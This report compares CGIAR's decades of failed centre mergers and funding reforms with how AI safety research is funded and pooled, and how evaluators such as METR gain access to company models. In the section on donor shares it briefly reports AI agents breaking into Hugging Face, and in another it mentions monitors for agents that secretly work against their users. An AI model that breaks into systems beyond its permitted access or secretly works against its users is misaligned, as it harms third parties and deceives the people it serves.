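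The centres also got in one another's way. CGIAR had set up some centres to work on a crop and others to serve a region, so the maize centre and the centre for tropical Africa both had good reason to breed maize in Africa. By the mid-1980s centres were also in conflict there over rice, cassava and sweet potatoes. Small national institutes complained that one centre after another demanded special attention for its crop. CGIAR's chair suggested that the centres work through a single regional organisation in southern Africa. The centres reacted with hostility, and the only result was a committee of their directors.

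### Why nobody could order a merger

Nobody owns CGIAR's centres, so nobody can merge them the way a company can merge two of its divisions. Donors can stop paying a centre, but they cannot dissolve it or give its laboratories to another one.

Each centre also has a host-country agreement, which gives it international legal status, tax exemptions and sometimes the land for its offices and genebank. The host government signed this agreement with a self-governing institute and may object if someone else takes control. In the *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023), which CGIAR commissioned from the consultancy Morrow Sodali, one centre's director general warned that a host government could take back the land and the tax breaks with "only one signature from the Minister".

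Finally, each centre had loyal donors. CGIAR decided by consensus, so a few donors could block a merger that everyone else wanted. As earmarked money grew, a centre could also ignore the common plan and still pay its staff.

Mergers therefore happened only when almost everyone agreed. The scientific case for combining the two livestock centres, in Kenya and Ethiopia, was obvious, but both boards agreed to disband only after about four years, two external reviews, a strategy paper, a working group, a task force and a planning committee.

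CGIAR came closest to a general reorganisation in 1994. McCalla's committee had drafted three options, one of which would have reduced the 18 centres to 10. A new chair feared that talk of closures would ruin his fundraising, and he persuaded donors to shelve the plan. The committee shredded all but three copies, and McCalla believes the only one left is his own. In 1999 donors also rejected a proposal to make CGIAR a single corporation, with the centres as its divisions.

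### Three reforms that left the centres in place

By 2000 only half of CGIAR's money was unrestricted, and total funding had stagnated. The 2001 reform was meant to bypass the centres by funding work on particular problems instead of funding institutes. Donors would fund large "Challenge Programs", each run by several institutions. The planners hoped to move half of all CGIAR research into these programs within five years, and centres that could not take part would gradually disappear.

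The centres saw the threat, so CGIAR tried to reassure them by choosing the first three programmes from proposals that centres had submitted and would lead. CGIAR started only four programmes in the five years, and they covered a small share of its research. The programme on water and food attracted at least $25 million of new money, but the donor government then changed its priorities, and the programme began competing with the centres for existing funds. A programme to breed more nutritious crops did better, bringing in a donor that became one of CGIAR's largest.

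CGIAR did close one centre in The Hague in this period, which advised national research institutes. After a review found that it had achieved little in 20 years, donors stopped funding it and moved its better programmes to the food policy centre. McCalla thinks the bad feeling this caused made later mergers harder.

CIMMYT and the rice institute nearly merged by choice. In 2003 they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to lead a review, which recommended a single board as the first step. CIMMYT's board, chaired by McCalla, was in favour. By the time the rice institute's board had to decide, its membership had changed, and it refused. McCalla believes a merger would have led to several others.

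By 2006 the unrestricted share of funding had fallen to 42 percent, and donors complained that the centres' work did not match CGIAR's priorities. The reform of 2008–2011 separated those who paid for research from those who did it. Donors set up the common fund, and the centres formed a Consortium with its own board and chief executive. The Consortium would receive money for agreed research programmes and hold the centres to performance contracts.

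But the centres had created the Consortium, and it reported to them. Özgediz thought the centres might have gained autonomy, because they no longer answered to the donors as a group. McCalla pointed out that all 15 centre boards were still there, now with another board above them, and that CGIAR had ended up with 15 programmes for its 15 centres. Both men wrote too early to judge the results, but the growth of Window 3 soon confirmed their doubts.

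This reform left CGIAR with two central offices, one for the funders and one for the centres. In 2016 the two sides agreed on a common framework that put the funders' council in charge of strategy and turned the Consortium into the CGIAR System Organization, with a new charter and a management board. The centres kept their own boards, legal status and donors. Within two years the funders had set up another group to look for "bold ideas".

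### One CGIAR

In November 2019 the group proposed the most ambitious plan so far, a common board to act "in effect as the single governance body" for all the centres (CGIAR 2019). Nobody could abolish the centres' boards without their consent, so the planners sought to put the same people on all of them. Under the timetable in CGIAR (2020), these eight to ten people would hold two thirds of the votes on every centre's board. The planners had meant to fill the remaining seats later, but dropped this plan when centres said it would conflict with their host-country agreements.

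Twelve centres signed an integration agreement in February 2023, and another joined them in October. Only the forestry and agroforestry centres stayed out. IPS had reported their votes against the merger in July 2020. These two centres combined with each other and now call themselves the Landscape Alliance, so they did not oppose all mergers.

Morrow Sodali surveyed 145 people across CGIAR in 2023 and interviewed 64. A third of respondents thought the new arrangement was fit for purpose, and 57 percent thought it was not. Seven people sat on 12 centre boards, each of which met twice a year, so they had 24 meetings to attend on top of CGIAR's own. CGIAR had hired them for about 30 days a year, but one reported working 120.

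To make this possible, centres had cut their board meetings from two or three days to two or three hours. Some boards could not make decisions because too few of the shared members attended. The shared members' majority gave CGIAR control of the centres on paper, but even when they attended they hardly ever used it, because most boards decided by consensus.

Some things did improve. Most people liked the new shared audit committee, and the rice, fish and water centres began sharing a finance chief and a board secretary. One centre board member said the centres competed less than before. But many interviewees asked why a centre should follow common priorities when only 30 percent of its money came from the common channel. One CGIAR's planners had expected donors to pool half of their money by the end of 2022, but donors fell well short of that.

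### The board of June 2026

CGIAR's board took the name Integrated Partnership Board in October 2024, but it still had to persuade the centres to accept its decisions after making them. A CGIAR governance paper argued that if the centres' own chairs sat on the board, nobody would need to "sell" its decisions to the centres later.

The funders adopted this idea unanimously, and the new CGIAR Board, with 12 centre chairs and six independent members, took office on 15 June 2026. This reverses the arrangement under One CGIAR, which had put central board members on the centres' boards. There are 12 chairs for 15 centres because the centre in Colombia and the genetic resources centre share a board, and the Landscape Alliance had not taken its seat, though CGIAR says the funders urged it to.

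The board is supposed to decide by consensus. If it cannot, the charter in CGIAR (2026) requires three quarters of all possible votes. A chair has one vote for each centre he or she represents, so the 12 chairs have 13 votes. With all six independent members in place, the total is 19:

votes needed = 0.75 × 19 = 14.25, so 15

Any five centres can therefore block a decision, and so can the independent members if they vote together. A centre can also leave CGIAR on a year's notice, and the board cannot stop it from raising its own money. The board can withhold common-fund money from a centre that defies it, but this is a mild threat to a centre that gets most of its income elsewhere.

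The chairs also have divided loyalties, because they must put CGIAR first on its board and their own centre first on that centre's board. A chair might vote to move a breeding programme to another centre, then have to defend her own centre's budget against the loss. CGIAR (2026), the paper that recommended the change, said the new board should approve rules for such conflicts as soon as it could, but left open who is accountable for what. The centres' own assembly, which the June changes abolished, had already asked for further reviews "in 2026 and beyond" in a letter quoted by CGIAR.

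### Is it the structure or the money?

McCalla's explanation is that CGIAR is a voluntary association with no central authority that can enforce change, so a single centre and its closest supporters can obstruct the rest. He adds that hopes of new money kept distracting CGIAR from the problem. By his count, it came close to restructuring the centres four times and backed away each time. Often a new chair had just arrived with a plan to raise more funds, and growth looked easier than closures. He would like CGIAR to consider having ten, eight or six centres.

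Özgediz describes the same resistance but is more sympathetic to the centres. He thinks CGIAR succeeded partly because its founders left science to self-governing institutes. CGIAR later created many ways to link them, including joint programmes, committees, reviews and common plans, but nobody studied the total burden these placed on scientists. He suspects that adding more did harm. He also thinks it was unreasonable to ask centres to give up some independence while each still had to raise its own money.

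To explain why particular reforms failed, he borrows a rule of thumb from management theory. Change happens only if

dissatisfaction × vision × first steps > resistance

Because the terms multiply, a reform with no practical first step will fail however unhappy people are. Having one or two CGIAR bodies for all of Africa was a popular idea, but each centre there also worked on other continents, so nobody knew where to begin. The rule is better for describing failures than for predicting them, since nobody can measure any of its terms.

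These accounts suggest that 15 separate institutes may simply be the wrong structure, or that centres may compete because funders reward them for it, and would do so under any structure. CGIAR's history allows a rough test of the two explanations, because in the 1990s the incentives changed much more than the structure did. Until then, most money was unrestricted and the World Bank's contributions supported the common plan. The centres largely kept to that plan, although they were just as independent as they are now. Once the Bank switched to matching other donors' contributions, McCalla writes, CGIAR's programme was merely the sum of what 18 centres had separately decided to do.

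That is good evidence that incentives matter. But the structure may also have been at fault, because the disputes over maize and cassava in Africa date from the 1980s, when the incentives were still fairly good. Supporters of a merger can also correctly point out that nobody has tried one on a large scale.

An example shows how the two causes interact. Suppose two centres want the same $4 million grant. If they bid separately, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, worth $2 million on average. If they bid together, they are sure to win, but coordination costs $0.4 million in total, which leaves each with $1.8 million, so they will probably compete. If the funder adds $1 million for a joint bid, each gets $2.3 million and they will probably cooperate.

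Merging the centres would not change these sums, because two departments of one institute would face the same choice if each had to cover its salaries from grants. A director could order the departments to cooperate, but nobody can give that order to two CGIAR centres. Funders have more power over the incentives than over the structure, because they can change how they give money without any centre's permission.

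McCalla recommends paying centres more unrestricted money the further they integrate: a little for real collaboration, more for shared facilities, and most for merging boards. Centres that saved money by combining their administration could spend it on research, and the fund would match that amount. He complains that one donor cut its core funding to CIMMYT and the rice institute after their merger failed, when it could have rewarded them for the joint programmes they did create.

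### The case for independent centres

The centres have their own arguments for staying separate. In *Why the CGIAR reforms may not achieve intended impact*, an opinion article about the plan for a common fund, Hartmann, then director general of IITA in Nigeria, objected that the new central body would contain no scientists and would have to hire the centres to do the research anyway. He also argued that giving money directly to centres makes them more stable, and makes research more relevant because donors often design this funding around local needs. CIMMYT's experience with USAID is a strong counterexample to his claim about stability. His argument about relevance is better, since a centre that has worked in Nigeria for decades probably knows more about Nigerian farms than a board that meets four times a year.

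Independence also allows different approaches to the same problem. Suppose two teams look for a wheat variety that resists a new disease, and each has a 30 percent chance of finding one. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. Merging them would help only if the combined team's chance were higher than that. But if both teams cross the same plants in the same way, they will tend to fail together, and the second team mostly duplicates the first. IPES-Food also worries about the choice of approach, because it thinks a single board could strengthen powerful donors who prefer conventional crop breeding.

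Separate centres can also survive trouble at headquarters. When One CGIAR's board was overstretched, the centres still had their own managers, staff and donors, and the research went on. Centres have sometimes rescued one another too. When civil war drove the West African rice centre out of Côte d'Ivoire, it moved into buildings in Benin that belonged to the centre in Nigeria. Small centres are less protected because they depend more on pooled money.

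The 2026 proposals include reducing CGIAR's central management to a small coordinating body and reviewing centres with budgets under $50 million. Such a review could affect much of CGIAR. In 2010, the latest year covered by Özgediz's history, nine of the 15 centres received less than $50 million, and those nine accounted for 45 percent of the funding. Some will have passed the threshold since, if only because of inflation.

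It is reasonable to look closely at small centres, because fixed costs take up a larger share of their budgets. If a board, an audit and a head office cost $3 million a year, they take up 6 percent of a $50 million budget but 15 percent of a $20 million one. But the size of a centre's budget does not show whether its research is good, and centres can share a finance chief without merging. A small coordinating body could help arrange that, but it would have little to offer a centre that refused unless it also had money to give out.

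## Who pays for AI safety research today, and how much of the money is pooled?

AI companies, governments and philanthropists pay for AI safety research, and they mostly decide separately what to fund. They have set up a few joint funds, but these are small, and the largest has made only one round of grants. The field has no equivalent of CGIAR's Council, where funders at least try to agree on a plan.

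### Companies, governments and philanthropists

The biggest gap in the figures is AI companies' own spending. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but gives no amount. A figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because training a chatbot to follow instructions is both safety research and product development. The sums could easily be large. If a company had 200 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing (both numbers are assumptions), it would spend $200 million a year, more than five times the entire budget of the largest joint fund.

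Governments publish more about what they spend. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems and develops technical standards. The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, are to give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Little of this is safety research in the sense used here, but companies can evidently give a lot when they contribute their own products instead of cash.

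Canada's programme is much smaller. It awarded $2.4 million (presumably Canadian dollars) to 12 projects in 2025, an average of $200,000 each (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Several countries' AI safety institutes also work together through an international network. *AI safety science*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes joint exercises in which the institutes checked how AI systems perform in different languages and assessed the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Such exercises need shared methods but no common budget. The British, Canadian and Australian institutes have also backed a joint fund, the Alignment Project.

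The best estimate of philanthropic funding for AI safety is roughly $450–750 million in 2024, inferred from a comparison with climate giving. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that donors gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The AI safety figure appears to cover policy work and training courses as well as research.

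Coefficient acknowledged that a large share of this money came from it and its main funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient has since grown quickly. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and was on track for $2 billion in 2026. But much of that is for causes other than AI safety. In July 2026 it announced a gift of $1 billion to GiveWell, which mainly supports health programmes in poor countries.

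### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first partners included Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several private funders had joined, bringing the total to over £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution).

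The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 percent of the applications. The winners work in eight countries. They include a Stanford team testing a method of training AI models that should give more predictable results, and economists at Yale and MIT studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. If all the money went to grants, the average grant was £450,000.

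The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how the project was meant to select proposals. Researchers at the institute would first screen short proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. They would then spend about three weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan, but would have no part in the final assessment. A separate panel would review the full proposals, and a selection board would decide which to fund.

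Outside advisers guide the project's research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. According to the guidance, the project considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. The guidance gives the advisers no role in choosing grants.

### Can the backers earmark their money?

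OpenAI's £5.6 million is the clearest case of pooling. The company says its grant does not influence selection and only lets the project fund more proposals that had already passed review.

Canada, by contrast, earmarked its contribution from the start. It offered up to $1 million "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The money supports four projects at Canadian universities, each with $165,000 for one year and the possibility of a second. All four belong to both Canada's own research programme and the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

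According to the guidance, some other backers might also depart from the common process by scoring proposals with their own methods. Each grant agreement is between the researcher's institution and "the funder(s)", and limits on publishing could depend on which funders supported the project. Companies could also apply, but they might get investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

The Alignment Project is therefore partly a single place to apply to several separate funds. CGIAR worked in much the same way in its successful early years, so this isn't necessarily a weakness.

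Some of the support comes as cloud-computing credits. Amazon's cloud-computing business offered £5 million in credits at the launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The announcements don't make clear whether the £27 million includes these credits. If it does, they make up nearly a fifth of it. A research team can use credits to run experiments but not to pay salaries, and it has to use them with the company that issued them.

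The grants are also shorter than the three-year grants that CGIAR's scientists complain about. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest. A grant could pay a doctoral student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD.

### The second round that did not open

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

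The institute gives no reason, but one likely factor is that the first round used up the money. According to the website, the project awarded over £27 million in that round, so a second would have needed new contributions. Britain was still willing to spend on AI safety. In October it announced £120 million, more than four times the project's total, but it described that money as being for the institute's testing, research and standards, and did not mention the coalition.

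CGIAR's donors gave money every year, and the World Bank covered some of the shortfalls. The Alignment Project's backers have funded one round of grants, so a team whose grant ends in early 2027 may have no second round to apply to, even if its results are good.

### Two funds of $10 million

The AI Safety Fund is older and has also struggled to continue. It began in October 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum is an industry body that the four companies founded.

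The fund has made two rounds of grants. It asked for proposals for the second round in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. That round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects out of over 100 that applied, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. Another, SecureBio, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm.

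An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an association of AI companies, then took over and now manages grants to people who test those companies' systems. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence of donor capture, which would require signs that the companies had steered grants away from awkward questions. The Forum plans to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects that deal with urgent problems, and mentions no new contributions.

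The newest joint fund is for research on the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents, working for different people, deal with one another. For instance, trading agents might crash a market even if each one works as intended. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, offered up to $10 million for this research, together with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supports the fund.

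Researchers could apply to the $10 million fund for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, enough for 33 grants at the lower limit or ten at the higher. The fund covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large groups of AI agents, the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor agents. Awards were due in autumn 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

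The three joint funds total about $56 million, but their donors overlap. Schmidt Sciences supports all three, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and ARIA each support two. If a few of these donors lost interest, all three funds would lose support.

### One donor and $160 million

In July 2026 a single donor, Coefficient Giving, committed almost three times as much, $160 million, to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before to do alignment research. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

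Resolution, which plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical work on alignment, is to receive a base of $108 million and can pass a small part of it to other researchers. Another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, but not on what its research finds.

The main advantage was speed. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project announced its grants more than five months after its deadline for first applications. It had over 800 proposals, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the wait matters because the systems under study may be out of date within months.

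That speed comes with dependence on a single funder. Coefficient provides all of Resolution's funding, whereas USAID provided 39 percent of CIMMYT's when it withdrew. If Resolution spent $40 million a year (an assumed figure), its base funding would last a little under three years. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

Coefficient is aware of this risk, and wrote in 2025 that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their funding from any one source. It also said that it usually advises other donors on their own giving instead of setting up pooled funds, mainly because a policy group gains influence from having the right donors, as when a group working on European policy has European money. This argument is weaker for alignment research, since a proof about how a model learns is equally valid whoever paid for it. It is stronger for evaluation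 research, because people will reasonably doubt a safety test funded by the system's developer.

Some research groups find several donors without a consortium. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that was planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, raised over $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the research centre CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI could probably survive the loss of one of them. But a group with five donors may have to write five sets of applications and reports, as CGIAR's centres have found.

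### Donors who own the same shares

Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the sale of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away around $40 billion, Berger said in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That total covers every cause, and Berger stressed that nobody knows what the new donors will choose. If 2 percent went to AI safety, it would be $800 million a year, more than the 2024 estimate for the whole field.

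The amount donors give depends on what their shares are worth when they sell them. Suppose a donor promises a research group the proceeds of a million shares, each worth $100 at the time. If the price falls to $60 before the donor sells, the group gets $60 million instead of the $100 million it expected.

A consortium normally protects researchers from this sort of swing, because one donor's bad year may be another's good one. The protection depends on how closely the donors' fortunes move together. If *n* donors give equal amounts, and each one's giving typically varies by *s* from year to year, then:

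typical variation in the total = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two donors' contributions. It is 0 if the contributions are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If ten donors' contributions each vary by 40 percent and are unrelated, the total varies by only 13 percent. If the donors all hold AI shares and *r* is 0.8, the total varies by 36 percent, hardly better than with one donor. With a hundred such donors, it would still vary by 36 percent. If a government with a steady budget supplied half the money, the variation would fall to 18 percent, although government funding can also change suddenly, as it did when USAID withdrew from CGIAR.

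Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Berger said that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. If future donors' wealth is in AI shares, a damaging report could reduce the money available for the next investigation.

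The link between share prices and safety funding is not always harmful. If shares rise because AI systems are becoming more capable, the funding and the need for it grow together. If shares fall because progress has stalled, there may be less urgent work to fund. The link is dangerous if shares fall after a serious accident, because donors would have less to give at a time when much more research was needed.

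Donors can reduce the risk by selling their shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, and research groups can build up reserves. The danger is that everyone makes plans before the money arrives. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Coefficient has already halved the minimum return it expects from a grant and suggests that expected AI wealth may be the reason.

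Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, has been through something similar. One of its most prominent donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The movement is still dealing with the consequences, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

### The laboratories' plan for a shared body

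AI companies could also pay for safety work together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

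By the end of the month the plan had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then decided to set up the body themselves. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

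The proposed model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and charges them fees to cover its costs. Fees would suit evaluation research because they arrive every year and do not depend on anyone's generosity. But a standards body mainly needs tests it can apply now, so it would have little reason to fund long-term alignment research. The companies would also be paying for their own supervision, and any consortium that takes money from such donors would have to consider how to limit their influence.

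### How much of the money is pooled?

The table sorts the funding by who decides where it goes. Earmarked money is programme-earmarked if the donor limits it to a subject or a group of applicants, and recipient-earmarked if the donor picks the organisation.

| Fund or grant | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project: OpenAI's contribution | £5.6 million | Pooled |
| Alignment Project: Canada's contribution | Up to $1 million | Programme-earmarked, for Canadian research |
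| Alignment Project: Amazon's credits | Up to £5 million | Usable only for cloud computing |
| Alignment Project: private investment in companies | Unknown | Probably recipient-earmarked |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Pooled |
| Multi-agent fund | Up to $10 million | Programme-earmarked |
| Canada's own programme, 2025 | $2.4 million | Programme-earmarked, from one government |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution | $160 million | Recipient-earmarked |
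| Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Recipient-earmarked |
| Britain's addition for its AI Security Institute | £120 million | Recipient-earmarked |

A few philanthropic funds also pool money from private donors. Coefficient names two, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but does not give their sizes. The Tactical Opportunities Fund also backs the Alignment Project.

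The three joint funds' $56 million is 22 percent of the total if we count only those funds and Coefficient's two grants, and 14 percent if we add Britain's £120 million. The strictly pooled share is lower, because some of the $56 million is earmarked. CGIAR's donors put about a third of their money into Windows 1 and 2, and reformers have criticised them for years for pooling too little. The AI figures are rough, since they cover different periods and omit many grants, as well as everything AI companies spend on their own safety research, none of which is pooled.

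## Where does the comparison between crops and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

Donors have a reason to pool their money when research helps people who didn't pay for it. Crop research often does, and so does some AI safety research. But AI companies can decide which scientists may study their models, and no company has that control over wheat. Some AI safety research could also help somebody carry out a cyberattack, which isn't a risk with a rust-resistant wheat variety.

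### Ten countries and one dollar

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is worth paying for. He needed only two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) recalls in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. Because everyone benefits from the same dollar at once, the rule is to add up what the next dollar is worth to each of them, and to keep spending until the sum falls to the cost:

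MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB is the marginal benefit, or what one country gains from the next dollar of research. MC is the marginal cost, which here is $1.

Suppose that each of ten countries gains $0.30 from every dollar spent on safety research, no matter who spends it. None will pay alone, because it would lose $0.70 on every dollar. But together they gain $3, so if each contributes $0.10, each has a net gain of $0.20.

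Additional spending usually brings smaller gains. Suppose each country's gain from the next dollar is $0.30 × 100 / (100 + G), where G is total spending so far in millions. At $200 million the gain has fallen to $0.10 per country, or $1 across all ten, so they should stop there. By then each has paid $20 million and received $33 million in benefits, a net gain of $13 million.

But a country does even better by leaving. The other nine would still find it worth spending $170 million, and the country that left would get $29.8 million in benefits without paying. If every country reasons this way, they leave until only four remain, and those four spend $20 million, a tenth of the best amount. None of the four leaves, because the other three would together gain only $0.90 from a dollar of spending and would stop paying.

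Real governments are less calculating than the example assumes, and CGIAR's donors did much better than it predicts. One very large donor can also change the result. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that a powerful state may gain enough from the research to pay for it regardless of what others do. If one country gained $1.20 from the first dollar it spent, it would fund some research alone, but far too little to meet everyone's needs.

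The rule also ignores the harm that taxes do to an economy, a limitation that Bergstrom (1993) discusses in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*. If raising $1 in tax costs the economy $1.25 (an assumed figure), the ten countries should stop at $140 million.

All of this applies to research on AI as well as wheat, provided each country can benefit from research it didn't pay for. That is true of only part of AI safety research.

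### How public is safety research?

A pure public good is equally available to everyone, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The economist James Buchanan called this definition "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, and very little safety research meets it completely. The table covers the results of research. The researchers and computers that produce those results are not public goods at all, since a computer running one experiment cannot run another at the same time.

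| Type of work | Example | Can others benefit without paying? | Who has a reason to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A way of training models to flatter users less | Yes | Everyone a little, nobody enough |
| Shared tests | A set of tasks that shows whether a model can break into computer networks | Yes, until developers train their models on it | Everyone a little, nobody enough |
| Work tied to one company's model | Repairing the software that monitors one company's AI agents | Not much | The company |
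| Findings that must stay secret | A reliable way round a model's safeguards | Only if somebody tells them | Those who are told |

Published methods are the closest match to a new wheat variety. Shared tests are nearly as public, but they become less reliable over time. If the tasks get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers, and researchers have to write new tasks. Wheat breeders have a similar problem, because rust evolves to overcome the resistance they breed into a variety. Keeping a test useful therefore requires steady funding, which is one of the better reasons for a consortium.

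Companies can pay for work that mainly improves their own products, but checking whether one company's model is dangerous matters to people who will never use that model.

Secret findings are what economists call a club good, because members can share them without using them up and can keep outsiders from getting them. A group of governments could reasonably pay for such findings together and share them among themselves, but CGIAR offers little guidance on how to do this because it gives its results to everybody.

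### Who may study the models?

Breeders can ask a CGIAR genebank for seed, but researchers who want to examine a leading AI model need permission from the company that built it, even if they have plenty of money.

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got unusually extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

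The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

Someone without access to the unreleased models could easily have missed this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump in ability and no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models are not (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

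Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, which makes a second opinion especially useful. If a CGIAR centre reports a higher yield, another breeder can check the result by planting the same seed.

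However, companies can grant access under agreed rules, and several have. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also supplied the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The terms of such agreements matter a great deal. Anthropic had the right to block *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it didn't remove any of the text. For the November assessment, METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings relied on it.

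Access on these terms did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

In October Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators also need income that the company doesn't control, which a consortium could provide.

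Consortium funding could not make AI evaluators such as METR fully independent of AI companies, because the companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for research free of charge. A company that dislikes a finding could stop cooperating, and money would do little to replace that access. A crop centre can build up financial reserves in case a donor leaves, but an evaluator cannot save up access to next year's model.

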